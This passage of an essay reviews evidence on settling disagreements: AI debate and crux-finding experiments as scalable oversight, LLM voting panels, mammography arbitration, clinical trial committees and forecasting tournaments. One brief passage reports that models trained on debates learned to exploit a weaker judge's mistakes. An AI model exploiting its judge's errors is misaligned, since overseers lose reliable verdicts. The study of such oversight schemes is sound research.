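The paper's abstract reports that debate improved accuracy by 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and by 4.7 for sceptics. These figures compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy after advice from a single adviser. Compared with their accuracy before the debate, both groups improved by about 7 points.

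The two groups differed in their response to a single adviser. When judges with mainstream views had the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 39.5% kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. This makes debate look especially good for the mainstream group, but the difference between the groups is uncertain. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over a single adviser wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.2). Neither was the difference between the two groups' responses in a model that allowed for each person judging several claims.

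A single adviser was more useful than a debate when it argued for the truth. Across the two groups combined, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% with a truthful adviser and fell from 61% to 37% with an untruthful one. If those rates held in general, a single adviser would beat a debate whenever it was right more than about 70% of the time. A judge with good reason to trust an adviser would therefore do better to consult it than to watch a debate. The judges in the experiment had no such reason, because the adviser was as likely to be wrong as right.

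The experiment is a weaker test of prejudice than it sounds, because sceptics started out almost as accurate as everyone else. Their general views can't have misled them much on these particular claims. Somebody who thinks masks are useless can still correctly say that cloth ones are worse than surgical ones. The cases where judges began with a wrong answer are a better guide to stubborn beliefs. Debate corrected 61.5% of these answers when the judge's initial confidence was below 40%, but only 33.3% when it was above 70%.

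Judges also remained overconfident after debates. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231, but they would have scored 0.21 by stating 70% confidence every time. With a single adviser, the score was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

The experiment also cannot show that the arguments mattered, because no group of judges read the sources without the arguments. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges did as well with quotations alone as with quotations and arguments, and the same could be true here. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges.

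#### Unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues chose ten topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. About half of the judges held a correct general belief about the topic, and half held a mistaken one. Each judge saw only one debate, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

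Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (*p* = 0.03), while the accuracy of judges with a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is more than twice as large as the one for COVID-19 claims, but the debate group started unusually low, and random guessing would have raised its accuracy to 50%.

Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. The average gain across the three groups is about 10 points, which is probably a better estimate than 16. The comparison with a single adviser is also less certain than the paper's summary suggests. The two conditions ended 9 points apart, and by a simple calculation the margin of error is about 15 points.

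One part of the experiment bears on Christiano's hope that people will do better on questions they never discussed. Some judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related statement. For example, a judge might read a debate about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

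These judges were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. The increase wasn't statistically significant. Carro and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the benefit seems to carry over, because these judges did about as well as those who answered the question under debate. But the difference between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so this is weak evidence that they performed equally well. The example also requires less of judges than Christiano has in mind, because a judge who has learned that supersonic airliners carried passengers can infer the second answer without having better intuitions about anything else.

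### Looking for the crux together

In all of these debates, the debaters had to defend the answers they were given. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let them change their minds. They drew on double crux, and their procedure is the closest of these AI experiments to what Alice and Bob would do:

1. Two AI experts separately answer a difficult multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning.
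2. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, lists every specific conflict it can find, and says whose argument is stronger on each one.
3. Each expert either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes out its reasoning again.
4. They repeat this until they agree, for up to five turns.
5. A weaker model acts as judge and gives the final answer.

The experts had no reason to deceive anyone. The researchers used 620 expert-level exam questions from three collections, keeping only those on which exactly one of the two experts was right at first. They tested two pairs of experts and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. For comparison, the judges also answered alone, after reading five turns of argument that each expert had written independently, and after reading a debate in which neither expert could change its answer.

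| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Independent arguments | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Looking for conflicts together | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better expert's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Jiang and colleagues emphasize that the new procedure reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for debate. But one of the two experts was always right, so a judge could get 50% by choosing between their answers at random. Debate did no better than that, so beating it is weak evidence for the new procedure. Independent arguments are a harder test, and the new procedure beat them by only 5 percentage points overall. It did much better than independent arguments with the second pair of experts and slightly worse with the first.

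The last row of the table gives a higher baseline. A judge who knew which expert was better and always followed it would have been right on 64.6% of the questions, without any discussion. To check whether the procedure merely let the better expert win, the researchers ran it again on questions where each expert was right about half the time. The procedure's average accuracy was about 59%, compared with 42% for debate. Always following the same expert would have given about 50%, so the experts learned something from their exchange.

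It matters a great deal how they change their minds. Ideally, an expert would abandon its answer often when it was wrong and rarely when it was right. The paper's counts of what each model did while the two disagreed give these rates:

| | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

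GPT-4o deferred almost every time, whether or not it had been right. Kimi K2 deferred much more selectively, and only its pair gained from the exchange. On the hardest set of questions, agreement between GPT-4o and Claude made judges less accurate. Judges were right 38% of the time after these exchanges, compared with 57% when they read independent arguments from the same two models.

The judge had little influence on the outcome. The experts reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and one judge accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The results are therefore evidence about two disputants trying to resolve their differences, and hardly any evidence about an arbiter. With more capable judges, debate did about 3 points better than the new procedure.

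The experiment also can't show whether looking for the crux was what helped. The experts in the new procedure had to list their conflicts and were free to change their answers, whereas the debaters could do neither. A third group, free to change their answers but not told to look for conflicts, would have separated the two effects. The experts also didn't really look for a crux in the sense that CFAR teaches, because they listed every conflict they could find, including ones that might not change either expert's mind.

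The two procedures also gave the judge different amounts of text. Both had a limit of five turns, but the experts stopped as soon as they agreed, and the judge then received their latest positions. After a debate, the judge received all five rounds. Jiang and colleagues don't report trying to match the lengths, so the debates may have been harder for a small model simply because they were longer.

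### Discussion or voting

If Alice and Bob have several friends with views on the question, they could all vote instead of discussing it. Experiments with groups of AI systems give some idea of what they would lose by not discussing it.

In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues gave three copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, different personas, such as a scientist and a student. The copies discussed a question and then either voted or kept talking until enough of them agreed. Groups that voted scored an average of 13.2 points higher than groups that sought agreement on three reasoning tests, but 2.8 points lower on three knowledge tests.

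The average for reasoning combines three tests with very different results. Voting groups scored 26.4 points higher on a set of murder mysteries, 13.1 points higher on a reading test, and 0.2 points higher on the third test. They also talked for longer, because they had to complete three rounds of discussion before voting, while groups that sought agreement usually stopped after one or two.

Since every group talked before it decided, these results don't show whether discussion is better than a vote without it. Kaesberg and colleagues came closer to testing this in a second experiment, which varied the number of rounds before the vote from one to ten. Accuracy tended to fall slightly as the rounds increased, though it rose again at the tenth. Adding more participants tended to help. In a further test, accuracy rose by up to 3.3% when each copy had to draft its own answer before seeing anyone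 else's. These results fit the theory of averaging.

The results for people in Carro and colleagues' study are similar. After reading a debate, some judges discussed it in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The researchers also calculated that if groups had voted, with more weight given to confident members, they would have been right 65.3% of the time. They describe this as a gain of almost 20 points over accuracy before the debate. Individual judges in the same data were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate, so the vote itself added roughly 4 points.

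These groups gained nothing from talking, while the groups in Buenos Aires gave better answers than the average of their first guesses. The type of question may explain the difference. A group estimating the number of steps inside an obelisk can work out a number that no member had thought of, but a group choosing between two statements can only move votes from one to the other. Unless somebody brings in new evidence, its members may follow the majority.

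AI judges sometimes switched to the majority's answer. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and instructed some to hold a true general belief and others a false one. When outnumbered, copies with the true belief gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while copies with the false belief adopted the correct answer 17.7% of the time. Requiring panels to reach agreement lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

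Discussion worked better when the panel contained different models. Panels of seven mixed models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so it isn't clear whether the models or the personas made the difference. In the mixed panels, a minority judge was less likely to give in when its belief was true than when it was false.

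#### One criticism or a whole argument

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. After rebuttals, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the three pairs of models where the critic helped, a single independent criticism supplied most of the benefit, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

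The researchers used a score that combines how well judges recognize correct and incorrect solutions. A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the study, objected that a judge who guesses at random can change this score just by saying "correct" more or less often. This is true in principle, but the paper's error rates mostly resolve the concern. With a critic, judges accepted incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as they did without one. If they had only become more reluctant to say "correct", they would have rejected more correct solutions too.

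In the other two pairs, the judge checked the solution for itself much less often after reading the critic's opinion. Judy might do the same if Bob raises an objection, weighing his word against Alice's when she could have checked the claim herself.

The critic in this study could agree with the solution, and the researchers accept that their version of debate isn't adversarial. Later rebuttals might be more useful against a debater who is trying to deceive the judge, as in the live human debates.

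### How far the results apply to people

The studies with human judges are the most informative, because the judges already had beliefs about the questions. They show that people who read a good case for each side tend to become somewhat more accurate, by about 7 points in one study and 10 in the other. But AI systems produced the arguments, and the judges had no opponent. Results from AI disputants or AI judges require more caution.

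#### Shared training data

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share mistakes, and two copies of one model will share even more. Alice and Bob may also have read the same books, but each has had experiences that the other hasn't. This is one reason people might gain more from talking to each other than AI systems do.

The choice of questions has the opposite effect. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which exactly one expert was right, which removed every shared mistake and every dispute in which both sides were wrong. Leading models answer only 20% to 40% of the hardest set correctly, so there must have been many questions that neither expert got right. If Alice thinks takeoff will be abrupt and Bob thinks it will be gradual, both may be wrong in different ways. If they are, and each can only keep their own answer or adopt the other's, the exchange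 will end in a wrong answer.

Shared data also affects AI judges. Several judges in Carro and colleagues' study were right about 85% to 90% of the time before reading anything, probably because the facts were in their training data. Reading the debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's went from 85.3% to 78.9% (a change that isn't statistically clear), and Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Human judges improved, so an experimenter who tested these debates only on Claude or Gemma would have drawn the wrong conclusion about people.

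#### No stake in the answer

GPT-4o changed its answer almost every time and lost nothing by doing so, but people who have defended a position for years have a reputation to protect. The COVID-19 judges who were most confident in a wrong answer changed it only a third of the time. A rule that stops an AI system from changing its answer too easily might make two stubborn people even less likely to agree.

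Researchers can instruct an AI judge to hold a belief, but it isn't clear what this imitates. Carro and colleagues told their judges to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that the models may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory. If so, some of the results reflect how a model responds to conflicting instructions rather than how anyone changes their mind.

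Rahman and colleagues tried to imitate their human judges more closely by giving GPT-4o each person's age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. After debates, these AI judges were right up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people. The personal details made the AI judges more accurate, but their verdicts matched the people's only 66.1% of the time, slightly less than GPT-4o's did without the details (67.9%).

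#### Persuasive skill

A language model can argue fluently, with citations, for either side of almost any question, which many people can't do, particularly for a view they don't hold. When a single adviser argued for a false claim about COVID-19, about half of the judges who had started with the right answer abandoned it. An unprepared human liar might have misled fewer judges, and an unprepared honest debater might also have corrected fewer. These experiments therefore test debate between two skilled and evenly matched advocates. If one debater is a better speaker than the other, the judge loses much of the protection that a second debater provides.

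Training could make this worse. Carro and colleagues mention research in which models trained on debates with a weaker judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. People who take part in many disputes before the same arbiter might also learn to exploit her mistakes, and under Christiano's procedure they are meant to get better at predicting her.

#### Questions with an answer key

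All these experiments need questions that somebody has already answered. Exam questions have a short list of options, one of them correct, and the experts' reasoning usually takes a few steps. Carro and colleagues describe their own task as structurally simple, because only the unfamiliar facts make it difficult. They wrote the statements without having specialists check them.

A dispute about the effects of a new policy has no list of answers to choose from, and the two sides may not agree on what would count as an answer. It may also be open to obfuscated arguments, as the physics problems at OpenAI were. Running short factual disputes thousands of times gives a more precise estimate of how well a procedure handles them, but it doesn't show whether the procedure would work on the kind of question for which Christiano proposed his.

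## Records of procedures in use where the truth becomes known

Some institutions settle disagreements by fixed rules on questions whose answers later become known. Their records cover far more cases than any laboratory experiment, and the people involved are doing their real jobs. But each procedure has only some of the parts of Christiano's, and the baseline for comparison differs from one set of records to another.

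| | Decomposition | Arbiter | Repetition | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer screening | No | Yes | No | The first reader's decision |
| Committees in clinical trials | No | Yes | No | The local doctors' decisions |
| Good Judgment Project | Optional | No | Many questions, with scores | People forecasting alone |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Optional | No | Four stages on the same questions | Other groups and simple algorithms |

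### Two readers and an arbiter

In England's breast screening programme, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small group decides. The tests then show whether the recalled women have cancer. If a woman who was not recalled has cancer, it is found later, when it causes symptoms or appears at the next screening after about three years.

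*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analyses a year of records from 33 English centres, covering 805,206 women. The records come from CO-OPS, a trial of how readers' performance changes as they tire.

| Who decides | Women recalled | Share of all women |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 38,295 | 4.76% |
| Either reader | 49,857 | 6.19% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 32,863 | 4.08% |

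The centres found 7,055 cancers, including 627 in women whom only the second reader had wanted to recall. The full procedure therefore seems to find more cancers than the first reader alone, while recalling 14% fewer women. Arbitration accounts for the drop in recalls. In a Dutch study of 99,013 mammograms, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, counting every woman whom either reader recalled raised the cancers found from 616 to 698, but also raised false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842.

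The English comparison only approximates a comparison with single reading, because the first readers knew that a colleague would also look. In *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*, Yee reports the researchers' warning that someone reading alone might behave differently. Only 12 of the 33 centres hid the first reader's decision from the second, so many second opinions were not independent.

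It is also unclear how much the extra cancers matter. The invasive ones averaged 14.2 mm across, compared with 16.7 mm for the other invasive cancers, and 30.5% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts), compared with 22.0% of the rest. Some of these would never have harmed the woman, so finding them can make readers' verdicts more accurate without making patients better off.

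#### Cancers that neither reader saw

The figure of 7,055 leaves out every cancer that the procedure missed. If we count only the cancers that screening found, the procedure finds 100% of them by definition.

Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, followed part of the same group until their next screening. They included 401,682 women whose two readers reported working without knowledge of each other's decisions. Adding together their figures for first and later screenings gives:

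| Readers' decisions | Women | Women with cancer by the next screening |
|---|---|---|
| Both recalled her | 12,667 | 3,251 |
| Only one recalled her | 14,262 | 680 |
| Neither recalled her | 374,753 | 2,925 |

Of the 6,856 women with cancer, 3,539 were diagnosed straight away, 813 had an "interval cancer", diagnosed between two screenings, and 2,504 were diagnosed at the next screening. Screening caught 81% of the cancers if we count only the first two groups, and 52% if we count all three. The second figure is too low, because some of the tumours found at the next screening were invisible or did not exist at the time of the first mammogram, but nobody knows how many.

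The choice also affects how good a single reader looks. The first reader had recalled 91% of the women in the larger group whose cancers the procedure found, but only 51% of the women in the group with follow-up who had cancer by the next screening.

The two readers also tended to miss cancer in the same women. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed cancer in about 1,550 women, but they both missed it in 2,925. Tumours that nobody could have seen explain part of this, and a tendency to overlook the same kinds of tumour may explain some of the rest. Arbitration can't help with either, because it starts only when the readers disagree.

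#### How well the arbiters chose

Quinn and colleagues measured agreement between readers, but their figures also allow a rough check on the arbiters. After arbitration, the centres recalled 15,979 women. If they recalled everyone whom both readers agreed to recall, the arbiters recalled about 3,312 of the 14,262 disputed cases. At least 288 of these women were diagnosed with cancer immediately, since at most 3,251 of the 3,539 immediate diagnoses can have come from the undisputed recalls. A random choice of 3,312 disputed cases would have included only about 158 of the 680 women in the disputed group who had cancer by the next screening, so the arbiters did a good deal better than chance.

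They may also have overruled some readers who were right. Up to 392 women whom at least one reader wanted to recall were not diagnosed immediately but had cancer by the next screening.

At least one reader had asked for these women to come back, but either the arbiters decided against it or the tests found nothing. Some of the cancers will have developed later. The 627 extra cancers in the larger group overstate the gain because nobody subtracted the cancers that the first reader had spotted and the arbiters then dismissed.

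Even so, the full procedure did better than the first reader alone would have. The first reader would have recalled 20,563 women, 3,513 of whom had cancer by the next screening. Assuming tests would have caught all of those cancers straight away, the full procedure still found slightly more (3,539) with 22% fewer recalls. About a tenth of the women had no follow-up results, which could shift these numbers a little.

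Similarly, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a Dutch study that counted interval cancers, reports that adding a second reader and a discussion of disputed cases raised the share of cancers found from 63.9% to 68.6%. Of the women with interval cancers, only one had been selected for recall by a first reader and then not recalled because of the discussion.

These are the best records of an arbiter at work, but they provide little evidence about Christiano's other two ingredients. The rules don't have anyone break the question into subquestions, and the studies don't track whether readers who lose an arbitration read later mammograms more accurately.

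#### Replacing a reader with AI

Researchers have tried for years to replace the second reader of mammograms with a computer. In CADET II, an English trial, one reader with computer prompts found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06, according to *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* But the single reader recalled more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

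A newer Swedish trial, MASAI, deals better with missed cancers because it counts the interval cancers in each group. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or screening in which an AI system decided whether a mammogram needed one reader or two. The system also helped readers detect cancers. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference is about 11 women, and by a simple calculation the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it.

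MASAI suggests that most mammograms don't need two human readers if something else can pick out those that do. It didn't test arbitration, because the two groups differed in who read the mammograms and what help they had. The result may also depend on the software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work up to 2025, found that the accuracy of AI systems varied so much between studies that a new programme would have to check the accuracy of its own system.

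*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, which addresses the cancers that both readers miss. Two people read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements, without seeing the AI system's opinion. If they decide against a recall and the system disagrees, two or three senior readers look again, with the suspicious areas marked. The system can therefore prompt a review even when the first two readers agree, which gives the senior readers a chance to correct a shared mistake. This will help only if the system's mistakes differ from those of the human readers.

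### Committees that check the doctors

In many clinical trials, a central committee of experts reviews what happened to each patient. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* explains the usual steps. A doctor at the local hospital first decides, for example, whether a patient has had another stroke. The hospital then sends brain scans, notes or video to the committee, which makes its own assessment. The researchers normally use the committee's assessment in the analysis, though they occasionally combine it with the local doctor's.

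Unlike most arbiters, the committee reviews cases whether or not anyone disagrees about them. Researchers can measure how often the committee and the local doctors differ, and whether the difference changes the estimated effect of the treatment, but they have no biopsy to show whose rulings were closer to the truth.

On average, the committees change the estimates very little. *Effect of utilizing either a self-reported questionnaire or administrative data* reports that a Cochrane review of 47 randomized trials found no difference between estimates based on committees' rulings and those based on local assessments. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* found the same in a trial of clopidogrel in 4,881 patients who had had a minor stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain.

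Committees and doctors can still disagree about individual patients. In a stroke trial in nine European countries, they gave different disability ratings in 25.8% of cases. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* nevertheless describes the estimates for all three drugs as similarly neutral. For one of them, metoclopramide, the odds ratio (1 means no effect) was 0.73 by the local ratings (margin of error 0.54 to 1.00) and 0.84 by the central ratings (0.62 to 1.14). The local result is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the central result is further from it.

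Many wrong rulings can leave the estimate of a drug's effect unchanged. Suppose a drug reduces the share of patients who have a heart attack from 10% to 8%, a ratio of 0.80. If doctors miss a fifth of the heart attacks in both groups, they record 8% and 6.4%, and the ratio is still 0.80. If they also record a heart attack in 2% of the patients who didn't have one, they record 9.8% and 8.2%, and the ratio rises to 0.84, making the drug look slightly less effective. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) points out that such mistakes also make it harder for a trial to detect a real effect.

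The calculation assumes that doctors make the same mistakes in both groups, which is reasonable if they don't know who received the drug. If they do know, their hopes may influence their rulings. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that, in such trials, local investigators slightly overestimated the hazard ratio for progression-free survival (a comparison of how quickly patients get worse or die) relative to central reviewers, but showed no such tendency for the share of patients whose tumours shrank. The evidence is limited because only about half of the trials that said they used both kinds of assessment reported both results.

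A committee can also reduce accuracy. It checks events that doctors have reported, so it removes false alarms but may reject real events that the hospital documented badly. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* gives the PARAGON-HF trial as an example. The result was borderline under the committee's rulings, but nominally positive under both the local doctors' reports and a second expert review with less strict criteria. It was close enough that the verdict on the drug depended on how much proof the arbiter required.

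### Teams of forecasters

Researchers can score forecasts against a clear answer once the outcome is known. The Good Judgment Project was one of five university groups competing in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years, from September 2011 to April 2013. Participants gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could revise them until each question closed.

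In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned some people to forecast alone, some to forecast alone but see the distribution of everyone else's forecasts, and some to work in online teams of up to 25, sharing news and criticizing one another's reasoning. (The project also ran prediction markets.) Within each group, some people received about 45 minutes of training in probability, some received training in imagining scenarios, and some received none. The researchers dropped the least effective options in the second year.

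The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question. Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original scale, so the scores here are half the published figures.

| | Year 1, no training | Year 1, probability training | Year 2, no training | Year 2, probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.195 | 0.180 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.195 | 0.170 | – | – |
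| In a team | 0.165 | 0.150 | 0.160 | 0.140 |

Working in teams improved forecasters' scores by about 0.03 to 0.04, and probability training improved them by about 0.015 to 0.025. People in teams updated their forecasts slightly more often, but the benefit of teams remained when the researchers adjusted for this.

Seeing other people's numbers helped much less than working with those people in a team. This suggests that team members gained from exchanging articles and arguments, though they had also received extra training in teamwork. Members who wrote more comments tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both years. That might be because discussion helped them or because keener people comment more.

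The paper compares the scores of individuals, so it doesn't test teams against the averaging baseline. A person who works alone can't reduce her errors by averaging her forecasts with other people's. Averaging a crowd's forecasts lowers the score by the variance of those forecasts. If the people working alone differed by a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, averaging their forecasts would have lowered their score by about 0.035, as much as teamwork did for untrained people in the first year. A fair test would compare the average of the solo forecasts with the average of the same number of team forecasts. Teams might well win, but averaging would help them less because members who have talked to one another make more similar mistakes.

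The evidence for teams is also weaker than the number of participants suggests. The main analysis appears to treat each forecaster as independent, although team members influenced one another. With about 177 people in each condition, there may have been as few as eight teams. The result held in the second year, when teams were smaller and therefore more numerous, but 86% of the participants had also taken part in the first.

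One forecasting question was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. Good forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. One surprise is weak evidence about teams in general, but we would expect this result if members had talked each other into greater confidence.

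In the second year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters into five elite teams. These "superforecasters" scored 0.095 in the middle weeks, far better than anyone else. The researchers had chosen them for their accuracy, so it is unclear how much of their advantage came from working together. They also made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

The training is more relevant than the teams to Christiano's hope that people will do better on questions they never discussed. A 45-minute lesson improved forecasts on new questions for months afterwards. Its advice included looking at how often similar events had happened and averaging several estimates. Scenario training, which taught people to use decision trees and so is closer to decomposition, helped less. But these people learned from a lesson and from seeing their scores, and the project didn't test whether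 they could have learned as much from an arbiter's verdicts on their arguments.

### A tournament of persuasion

The Good Judgment Project asked about events a few months away. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on much longer-term dangers to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts.

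Over four months, they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The incentives rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. An argument that persuaded others of something false was therefore not supposed to pay. In spite of this, the two groups' views converged very little, and they remained furthest apart on AI. (The Institute later had a smaller group of people who disagreed about AI risk look for cruxes.)

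If people barely change their forecasts, that doesn't prove the procedure failed, because someone who is already right shouldn't change theirs. To find out who was right, the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to score the questions whose answers are now known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 questions.

On these questions, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both the experts and the superforecasters did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't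 happen, which suits these algorithms.

Superforecasters and experts tied overall, but the results varied widely by subject. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four questions about AI performance, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. On clean technology, experts were further off than superforecasters. Experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

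Taking the midpoint or having the groups persuade each other to agree would have helped little with mistakes like these, because both groups erred in the same direction. On the Olympiad question, the forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% score 0.95 and 0.84, and their midpoint scores 0.89. Across all the questions, though, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than assuming no change, and none that it was more accurate than extending the trend.

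That gain came from combining forecasts, and researchers could have had some of it without asking participants to persuade each other. The Institute's summary compares different groups of people, rather than the same people's forecasts before and after they argued. Scoring the first and last forecasts on the 38 questions would be a useful next step. It would need a control group that revised its forecasts without arguing, since participants could also have learned from four months of news.

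Accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, which is the most discouraging result for disputes about the distant future. If the more accurate forecasters had mostly been worried, or mostly unworried, an outsider would have had some reason to favour their view. The next group of questions comes due in 2030, when the Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over eight years see the long-term risks differently.

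## Case reports and testimony where the truth stays unknown

For most disputes, nobody will ever compile evidence of the right answer comparable to three years of follow-up on a mammogram. People who have tried structured procedures on such disputes have instead recorded things like whether anyone changed their mind, how many hours it took, and whether the two sides found a crux. These records can show whether people manage to carry out the steps, but not whether the disputants' beliefs became more accurate.

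### Scientists who test their disagreement together

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists with opposing views design a study together, sometimes with a neutral colleague as arbiter. The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman worked this way in 2001, with one of them as arbiter. They asked only whether putting a problem in terms of frequencies stops people from judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

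The Cogitate consortium addressed a much broader dispute about how the brain produces consciousness. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and places it mainly towards the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely in a burst of activity called "ignition", in which the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central.

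Supporters of two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace and integrated information, worked with a group of neutral researchers. Before any testing, they all agreed on the predictions and on what would count as passing or failing. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The neutral researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letter shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

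| | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds what a person sees | Mostly at the back | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Both areas held the type of image, but the prefrontal cortex held little about which way it faced |
| What happens while the image stays on screen | Activity at the back lasts as long as the experience | Prefrontal bursts when the image appears and disappears | Activity at the back lasted, but there was generally no burst when the image disappeared |
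| Which areas work in step | Areas at the back, continuously | Prefrontal and visual areas | No lasting synchrony at the back, some between frontal and early visual areas |

Each theory got some predictions right but failed on at least one that its supporters had considered important. Faulty equipment is unlikely to explain the missing burst because, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out, the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when an image appeared, and other parts of the brain responded when it disappeared. The consortium declined to judge between the theories, and supporters of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data.

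The brain recordings therefore settled several subquestions but not the main question. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen that this might happen. They could test where in the brain each theory places consciousness, but not the theory's core mathematical idea, so the predictions were never cruxes for a theorist prepared to give up the location and keep that idea.

This may be a common problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, explains that the designers need experiments about which every theory predicts something. Some theories can make a prediction only with extra assumptions, and their supporters then have little confidence in it. The designers may end up testing a peripheral claim because it is the only one on which all sides can commit to a prediction.

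The consortium set pass marks only for the theories. Measuring how far their supporters' views moved would require asking each supporter, before and after the study, how probable they thought it was that the theory was true. Still, supporters have continued testing. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues' *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026) extends the tests to monkeys and mice. Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi helped write both this protocol and the human study.

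#### Who changed their mind

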